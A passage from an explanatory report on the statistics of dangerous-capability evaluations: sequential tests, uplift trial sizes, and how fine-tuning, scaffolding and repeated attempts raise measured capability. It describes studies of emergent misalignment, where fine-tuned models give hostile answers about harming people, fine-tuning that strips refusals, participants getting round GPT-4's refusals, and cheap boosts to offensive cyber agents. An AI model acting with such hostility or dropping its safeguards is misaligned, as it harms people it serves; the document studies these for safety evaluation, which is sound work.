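5. Otherwise they run another trial.

If the model never succeeds, Λ reaches the lower limit after 30 failures. A success in any of the first eight trials raises the alarm at once. A first success between trials 9 and 30 cancels about 24 failures, so the model then needs 54 failures in all to be cleared.

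A fixed-length test would need 46 trials, with at most one success allowed, to achieve similar error rates. The sequential test takes about 33 trials on average for a model with a 1% success rate and about 14 for one with a 10% rate. Wald's limits are approximate, and here the actual false clearance rate is 5.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim average savings of up to 40% for their version of the test when the capability is absent. An evaluator still has to plan for longer runs. In this example, about 18% of safe models would have their first success between trials 9 and 30, and clearing them would take at least 55 trials.

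### E-values

The sequential probability ratio test fixes both stopping limits beforehand. Evaluators who want to stop whenever they like, or to choose each task based on earlier results, can use e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a series of bets.

The evaluators start with an imaginary $1 and bet against the null hypothesis on every trial, at odds that must give them no expected gain if the null is true. Their chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so they can reject the null at the 5% level whenever their total reaches $20. For a test at significance level α, the total needed is 1/α dollars.

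Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model's success rate, p, is at least 10%. One suitable bet starts with $1 and multiplies the money by 1.1 after each failure and by 0.1 after each success. The average multiplier is then 1.1 − p, which is exactly 1 at the 10% threshold and lower for more capable models, so the bet makes no profit on average if the null is true. If the model keeps failing, the money passes $20 after 32 trials. An exact test with a fixed sample size would need 29, so being able to check after every trial requires three more failures.

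The evaluators can also change the bet or the task between trials, as long as they commit to both before seeing the next result. This suits red-teaming, in which experts look for weak points and then concentrate on them. Zhou and colleagues apply this approach to audits that search for types of input on which an AI system performs badly. In their simulation of a system with a hidden weakness in chemistry, an auditor who already knew the weakness's location needed only about 15 to 25 observations to prove it existed.

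Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. In the same experiments, auditors who used less effective search strategies often passed flawed systems. The tests were still mathematically correct, because a pass meant only that those strategies had not found the flaw. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can reliably certify a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget chosen in advance. Adaptive testing can therefore reveal danger quickly, but clearing a model takes longer and depends on the quality of the search.

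Choosing tasks strategically doesn't always save time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to predict which questions would narrow the interval fastest, but picking questions at random worked better on some datasets.

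### How much can early stopping save?

The largest reported savings come from optstop, another tool from the UK AI Security Institute, whose stopping rule has a different purpose. It estimates the score as results arrive and normally stops when the interval around that estimate is narrow enough. Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each, and recorded when optstop would have ended them. Stopping then would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For questions scored only as right or wrong, the saving was 59% to 84%.

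Pilditch requires the questions to come in random order and those within a group to be similar enough to be interchangeable. Ten attempts at each of 200 questions include many repeats that add little information. Smaller evaluations have fewer repeats to cut, so an agent evaluation with 30 tasks is unlikely to save as much.

A narrow interval also doesn't guarantee a low risk of false clearance. After a run of failures, the estimate settles near zero before a rare success has had much chance to occur. Optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine evaluations had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. In Bayesian statistics, the conclusions from a given set of data don't depend on why the evaluator stopped. This doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of dangerous models will pass, so a developer that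 has promised such a limit needs a test designed to meet it.

A sequential test also doesn't correct for related attempts. Suppose a model always completes 10% of tasks and never completes the rest, and evaluators make eight attempts at each of four tasks. The model has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing all 32 runs, and whenever it does, the bet described above will wrongly clear it. Evaluators who plan to stop early should use a new, unrelated task for every trial.

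## How many people must a trial of AI assistance include?

In an uplift study, each participant counts as one observation, even if they attempt several tasks and send hundreds of prompts, because all of their results depend on the same person's skill and patience. If participants work in teams, each team counts as one. Most uplift studies are small because people cost far more than agent runs. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks. Four don't report how many people took part, and three others had only 8, 10 and 25 people per group.

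### What the comparison group is for

In a randomized uplift trial, evaluators recruit people who resemble the likely misusers and randomly assign each to one of two groups. One group gets the model and ordinary resources such as internet search, while the control group gets only the ordinary resources. If 10% of the people with the model succeed, it may have helped them a great deal or not at all, depending on how many succeed without it. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in skill and motivation between the groups, and the statistical test allows for those.

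The comparison weakens if people don't keep to the resources they were given. If a fifth of the people in the model group never use the model, the average effect shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs about 56% more people (1/0.8²) to detect it. Secret use of AI in the control group also shrinks the measured effect.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes what was probably the largest trial of this kind at the time. The trial's 100 participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the experts and half of the students, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet. The others had only the internet, so there were four groups of 25.

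Each participant had five hours to complete five research tasks, which covered the main stages of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used the model. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students.

OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, each task and each of the two populations, then applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. None of the differences was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

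The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' larger gain therefore doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI.

### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who search many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI's study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate, and a single test of it would have been significant. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, which means running many tests until a weak result looks significant.

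The correction can make a real gain much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 raises experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, scores on one task have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one person's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people per group, an uncorrected test of one task would detect the gain about 45% of the time. Correcting for ten tests of accuracy, one for each task in each population, would reduce that to about 15%. A single test of each person's average over the five tasks would detect the gain about 75% of the time, because averaging removes some of the luck in individual scores.

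Marcus was less convincing when he compared GPT-4 users doing better on all five expert tasks to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. The same experts did all five tasks, so a group that happened to have more skilled people would tend to do better on every one. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed above, the chance of such a result without any uplift is about 10%.

The test of total accuracy has its own weakness, because researchers who choose their main measure after seeing the results can pick whichever one supports their conclusion. Evaluators can avoid both problems by naming one main outcome before the trial and treating the others as secondary. Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

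OpenAI accepted part of the objection in its original report. It wrote that many statistical methods are designed to minimize false positives, but that a false negative may be far worse in evaluations of model risk. Given that view, it should have relied less on a correction that makes false negatives more common.

### What 25 people per group can detect

For an average score, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is approximately

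**d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/n)**

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 from 80% power. For 95% power, 1.645 replaces 0.842. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

| People per group | Detectable difference at 80% power | At 95% power |
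|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.24 standard deviations | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.47 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 77 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

A difference of 0.7 standard deviations is large. The average person with the model does better than about three-quarters of the people without it. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points, this difference equals 1.4 points on OpenAI's scale, well above the gain of 0.88. At that standard deviation, evaluators would need about 64 people per group to detect a gain of 0.88 on one task with 80% power, and about 790 to detect the students' gain of 0.25.

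OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. Cost and time limited the number of participants, and so did security, because every repetition of the study teaches more people about biological threats. Trials in most other fields don't face this security constraint.

A trial can include fewer people if it reduces the variation between them. If a skills test before the trial correlates at 0.6 with the final score, adjusting for the test result cuts the number of people needed by about 36%. This variation can be large. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a RAND study in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without a chatbot. RAND later added a team with long experience of language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that the choice of people seemed to matter more than access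 to the model.

### One expert in 25 against four in 25

Average scores can hide large gains by a few people, which may be more dangerous than a small gain for everyone. OpenAI therefore also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10. Marcus pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He read this as a possible fourfold increase that deserved serious follow-up.

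Five of the 50 experts succeeded. If GPT-4 made no difference, randomly dividing the experts would put at least four of those five in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. This probability is the p-value of Fisher's exact test, and it is far from significant. But the approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.5 to 33, so the result is compatible with either no uplift or a very large one.

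If the true rates were 4% and 16%, Fisher's test with 25 people per group would detect the difference only about 22% of the time. For 80% power, the usual approximate formula gives roughly 75 people per group, and Fisher's test, which is more conservative, requires about 90. Even if nobody in a control group of 25 succeeds, at least five of the 25 people with the model must succeed for the result to be significant.

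The table gives approximate numbers for other success rates, using one-sided tests. With the smallest numbers, exact tests need noticeably more people.

| Success rate without and with the model | People per group for 80% power at the 5% level | 95% power at the 5% level | 95% power at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 340 | 600 | 990 |
| 5% and 15% | 110 | 190 | 320 |
| 5% and 25% | 40 | 70 | 110 |
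| 1% and 5% | 220 | 390 | 640 |

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power, which requires about 75% more people than 80% power. Harder tasks also require more people. To detect the fivefold uplift in their example, a trial needs about 70 people per group if 5% succeed without the model, and about 390 if only 1% do.

Counting only the people who pass a cutoff also discards information. If scores follow a normal distribution and about 10% of people reach the cutoff, comparing the shares who reach it takes about three times as many people as comparing average scores. Evaluators can reduce the number of people they need by recording how far each person gets, but a poor scoring rule can hide partial progress. Walsh notes that under OpenAI's rule, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so they could score about the same as people who had found nothing.

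### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's participants wrote answers and did no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial of practical skills, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a research organization, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled a dangerous procedure without producing anything dangerous. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The 76 people in the control group could use only the internet.

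The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result excludes very large effects on the main outcome for these novices and models. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial of this size would almost certainly detect a fivefold uplift, so it meets the standard Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for an effect of that size. An evaluator who had set a threefold margin in advance could also have concluded that the uplift was below it, because the whole interval lies below three.

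The trial can't exclude a doubling of the success rate. It would have needed about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 440 per group for a 95% chance. With 77 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if AI assistance raised the success rate to a little over 20%.

Because so few people completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model with partial pooling. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. These results make a modest benefit more plausible than none, and a tripling of the chance of success unlikely. The estimate uses more of the data than the main test, but the researchers developed the analysis after seeing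 the results and chose this model from several.

People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The share of people who reached a given step was higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons, because everyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. On one basic task, 80% of regular attenders with AI succeeded, compared with 63% without it (p-value 0.025). That result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks. It also leaves out people who dropped out, and access to AI may have affected who stayed.

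The trial may have understated what the models could do. A member of the trial team notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models find mistakes (METR, 2026). A determined attacker could spend longer learning to use the models, and other companies might later build tools that make them more useful.

### What later evidence has added

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on a task with a planning stage that needs no manual skill. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main obstacle.

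Another possible explanation is that many participants, according to the notebooks, requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). But the 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so a correct plan might not have helped everyone as much. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

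No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public yet. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and cites the trial of mid-2025 models.

The evidence from computer-based tasks is stronger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is the fourfold gain in the Scale AI trial mentioned earlier, but it compares odds rather than success rates. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On one long-form test, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. A gain this large on computer-based tasks makes uplift in the laboratory more plausible, but it is not a measurement of laboratory uplift.

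### Should uplift studies test hypotheses at all?

Some researchers think the search for statistical power is misguided. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the whole procedure. After a second attempt and a final laboratory check, three people with the model and two without it had confirmed successes.

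With five people per group, Fisher's test is significant only if the groups differ by at least four successes. The researchers object to a formal test not only because their pilot was small, but also because they think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for one to make sense. In their view, researchers should record where people get stuck, what mistakes they make and how they use the model's advice. In preparatory sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This mistake, which a significance test would not have revealed, suggests that refusing to give instructions for specific equipment might be a useful safeguard.

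Romero-Severson and colleagues still want large studies. Their rule of thumb sets the minimum size of the group with the model at 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people. The rule makes some sense, because even a 1% success rate matters when attackers rarely give up. Someone who succeeds in 1% of attempts and gives up after 1% of failures has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding. However, if each participant has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the group would need 299 people.

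The case for description is strong when the purpose is to understand how a model helps or to design safeguards. Rodriguez and colleagues used this kind of record to show that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, had held people back. The case is weaker when a company has to decide whether to release a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that uplift studies don't currently feed into a "go/no-go" decision, but company policies with capability thresholds call for one. Without a margin and an error limit set in advance, a developer could describe almost any result as reassuring.

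The equivalence tests that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend are better for clearance decisions. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without the model, that the model makes no difference, and that evaluators want to show it raises the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. They need about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this, and about 410 for a 95% chance. A smaller study can reveal a large danger or help researchers plan a better trial, but it can't support the claim that the increase is below 5 percentage points.

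### Guidelines for trials

Reporting standards for AI evaluations have only recently begun to cover human trials. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the 2025 reporting standard STREAM covers chemical and biological evaluations but excludes randomized trials with people. RAND also published preliminary advice on evaluating general-purpose AI in 2025. The 2026 paper offers 33 guidelines for trials. For example, researchers should use the same model version throughout, check whether the control group uses AI, and state which people, tasks and models their conclusions apply to. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

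One of the guidelines conflicts with the advice to worry more about missed dangers. It calls for a p-value below 0.005 before researchers claim a new effect of AI, because false positives could mislead a young field. If a model raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, a trial with 77 people per group has about a 67% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, but only about a 30% chance at the 0.5% level.

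The guideline's 0.005 threshold is less harmful if developers don't wait for results to meet it before acting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends grading results as suggestive, strong or very strong, and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals. Developers could then add safeguards when evidence of uplift is only suggestive. The strict threshold would be more useful for claims that uplift is below a safety margin, because it would make developers less likely to wrongly clear a model.

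The same paper reports that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size. Evaluators who plan a trial around the gain in an earlier small study may therefore recruit too few people, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. They can avoid this by planning for the smallest effect that would worry them.

### Models change before the results arrive

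The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and *METR* describes the results as a snapshot of mid-2025. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, many users had already replaced the models in the trial.

A larger trial would be more precise but might take even longer. METR therefore proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from the release schedule, and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using large trials to find where models help people, then building quick tests of those points. Evaluators would still need a way to predict each new version's uplift from these quick tests.

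Testing several models in one trial also reduces the number of participants needed. Three separate trials with 77 people per group would need 462 participants, while one trial with three AI groups and a shared control group would need 308. According to METR's account, adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, because most of the costs are fixed. But evaluators still need a separate group for each model to measure how much that model helps. In the Active Site trial, participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result describes the effect of access to all of them together.

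The account also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. Evaluators would then have to keep recruiting for the control group too, because people's general skills and the information available online change over time. If evaluators compared this year's AI users with last year's control group, they could mistake those changes for uplift.

A twice-yearly schedule is acceptable only if companies can correct their decisions. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers gives more uplift than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards, although users will have had months of access by then. METR warns that the proposal does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. A company that plans to publish a model's weights would therefore need the trial results before the release.

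## How far can fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computing power raise a measured capability?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain the model, build better tools around it or run it thousands of times. Customers who can use a model only through the developer's servers have fewer options, but they can still write their own scaffolds, pay for more attempts and sometimes fine-tune the model on their own data. An evaluation measures the success rate for one combination of training, tools and number of attempts. Later users can copy or improve on that combination, so the best rate they can achieve is at least as high as the true rate in the test.

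Let p(c) be the model's success rate in configuration c, which covers its training, scaffold and computing budget. Safety depends on the maximum of p(c) over all the configurations that an attacker can afford and knows how to build. The evaluators' configuration is usually one of these, so its success rate is a lower bound on the maximum. After 30 failures in 30 trials, the upper confidence bound of 9.5% accounts for chance in the tested configuration, but not for the possibility that an untested configuration works better.

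A measured score isn't always a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. An attacker with less skill or money than the evaluators may never match it, and leaked answers can inflate it. Some modifications also make a model worse. Only measurement can show how far fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computing power can each raise a score, and the answer differs between them.

### Adding skill and removing refusals

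Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous task by teaching it to do something new or by stopping it from refusing to do something it could already do. Evaluators can tell these apart by testing the released model, a version trained only to stop refusing, and a version also trained in the dangerous subject. In the earlier example, a model completed 2 of 100 harmful tasks with its refusals in place and 60 without them. If training in the subject then raised the count to 66, an attacker would gain 58 tasks by removing the refusals and only 6 by adding skill.

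In August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that it had tried to make as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

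The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in each subject. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It improved on the released model mostly because it no longer refused to answer and was better at using a web browser. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the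 retrained one beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the obstacle, even after training aimed at that skill.

The cybersecurity version gained less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 competition exercises, but its score on professional-level exercises rose by no more than chance could explain and stayed slightly raised but below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High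 in either area even after this training, and OpenAI released the original model.

The study is much better evidence about an open-weight release than a test of the released version alone, but some of its confidence intervals were several points wide, so it could have missed a small gain. Wallace and colleagues also list ways an attacker might do better, including larger and more varied training data, more elaborate scaffolds and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they report that OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same filtering, scored about the same on biology as gpt-oss, so restoring the documents may not bring a quick gain.

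They did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look stronger relative to those models than it is. This supports their conclusion that the release added little to what attackers could already get, but it doesn't help show that gpt-oss was below a fixed limit. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

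### Training that changes behaviour unexpectedly

People can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on a public collection of harmless instructions, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

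Before this training, the Llama model gave only one such answer to the 330 requests. If the requests were a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1.4%. A single pass through harmless training data raised the rate to more than ten times that bound. Even if the original estimate was sound, users of the fine-tuned model could have learned very little from it.

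In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including some about harming people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the reported rate of about 20% came from eight questions that the original team had selected for interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

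Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters (individual weights). Across all 13 models, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

Other training data have produced large effects in smaller models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, training the similar Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code had a significant effect in only one of two runs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after narrow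 training in medicine, finance and sports. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers to only 168 prompts, so it is less precise than a rate from 1,344 independent answers would be.

The broadest comparison so far finds no clear link with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

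**(r′ − r) / (1 − r)**

The score is the increase in bad behaviour after training, divided by the largest increase possible. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and the two newest models scored lowest. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, which is a serious weakness given how often Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs disagreed.

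Even the score of 0.001 may be a lower bound, because the training method that Domingues and colleagues used changes only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network, and another method might affect the model more. Results also depend on which questions are asked. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but it clearly increased discrimination.

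None of these studies shows that narrow training makes a model more skilled at dangerous tasks. In the eight-model comparison, general ability fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points in two models and changed by less than 2 points in the others. Behaviour changed least on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Evaluators who test a version without refusals have therefore already allowed for most of the risk from narrow training, but a company that cleared a model because it refuses harmful requests has not.

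Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training early to avoid emergent misalignment. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task without showing it. However, they counted a version as safe if its behaviour was not significantly worse than that of a model trained on secure code. An equivalence test would be more convincing.

### Five modifications for less than $36

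An attacker can also change the software around a model or the computing power it uses, without changing its training. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much several such changes could raise a model's capability on a very small budget. It used one open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and three sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. The sets were InterCode CTF, from a competition for high-school students; the harder NYU CTF, with 200 tasks; and Cybench, with 40.

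They tried five modifications without using a stronger model or outside information. The table shows the results of each with 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, which cost less than $36. A round is one exchange between the model and its tools, and the standard limit was 20 rounds per attempt.

| Modification | What 8 GPU-hours allow | Possible with only one chance at the target? |
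|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds | No |
| Allowing more rounds | 5 attempts of 50 rounds | Yes |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | Up to 15 attempts | No |
| Training the model on its own successes | Training, then up to 3 attempts | Yes |
| Letting the model redesign its workflow | Redesign, then up to 3 attempts | Yes |

Wei and colleagues used InterCode CTF for the fixed-budget comparison. After removing 10 broken tasks, they kept 54 for developing the modifications and 36 for testing them. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, raising this to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Simple repetition also produced large gains.

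Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with many. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, two attempts would have raised the score from 58% to 82%, and 15 would have solved almost every task. In practice, extra attempts helped less and less, presumably because the model could rarely or never solve some of the tasks.

Training the model on its own successes helped more than one might expect from only 33 solved examples. But training for longer made its answers more alike. After ten passes through the examples instead of five, the model did better on a single attempt at the development tasks but worse over many attempts. An evaluator who measured only single-attempt performance would misjudge how longer training affects an attacker who can make many attempts, and vice versa.

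Thirty-six tasks are too few to estimate precisely how large the gain would be on other tasks. A rise from 58% to 81% is roughly equivalent to solving eight more of the 36. If eight tasks changed from failure to success, the exact 95% interval for the share of similar tasks that would change runs from about 10% to 39%. Wei and colleagues' own intervals reflect variation between attempts at the same task, but not differences between tasks. They also used results on the test tasks to choose the best setting for each modification, which may slightly exaggerate the gains.

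The study shows that a fixed test can miss a large capability gain that costs only $36. It doesn't show that spending $36 makes a harmless model dangerous, because the tasks were school-level exercises and the model was already solving most of them. The attackers in the study were quite limited. Real ones could add web browsing, inspect the failures themselves or use better training methods.

### One success in k attempts

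An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. When p is 1%, it is 63% for 100 attempts, as mentioned earlier, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. It reaches 95% after 299 attempts.

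Evaluators need 299 straight failures to rule out a 1% success rate at the 95% level, and an attacker with a 1% success rate needs the same number of attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The numbers match because, after n straight failures, the upper confidence bound is the success rate at which n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing a success. A test with n straight failures alone therefore cannot show that an attacker who makes n attempts is likely to fail. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has less than a 10% chance of success, evaluators need about 28 times as many straight failures as the attacker has attempts, or 2,844 failures for 100 attempts.

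Evaluators usually estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include at least one success:

**1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

If all n runs fail, this formula gives zero for every k up to n, which looks much more reassuring than it should. For example, 12 failures in 12 runs give an estimated pass@12 of zero, but the 95% upper confidence bound on pass@12 is 95%.

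Evaluators have allowed very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 12 for OpenAI's o3, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 for OpenAI's o1 in a joint test by UK and US government institutes. They recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has.

The formula for independent attempts can greatly overstate the effect of repetition when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's average success rate is 1%. If it has a 1% chance on every task, 100 attempts at each task will solve about 63% of them. If it always solves 1% of tasks and never solves the rest, 100 attempts at each will still solve only 1%. Evaluators therefore need results for each task, not just the average, to estimate what repetition would achieve.

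For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues allowed for related attempts by replacing k with k raised to a power α:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When it is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, so a 1% success rate per attempt gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, instead of 63%. They fitted the curve to their results on professional-level exercises and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of them. They call the method naive, and it assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the data.

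Some targets don't allow repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues call an environment "stateful" if it keeps a record of earlier actions that the attacker can't erase. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a network may block an address after suspicious activity. The attacker then has to prepare elsewhere and succeed the first time, so the relevant measure is the success rate on a single attempt. But someone who has copied a program to their own computer can attack the copy as often as they like. Wallace and colleagues similarly think that hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but that the need for that many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

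The attacker also has to recognise a success. In cybersecurity this is usually easy, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. In biology, a model might produce 100 laboratory plans of which one is correct, but a novice would still have to find it, perhaps through slow and expensive experiments. A high pass@k is therefore more worrying for a cyberattack than for a laboratory plan. OpenAI found that taking the most common of several answers did not improve gpt-oss's biology scores, so agreement among the model's answers was a poor way to pick the right one.

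### One model, two harnesses

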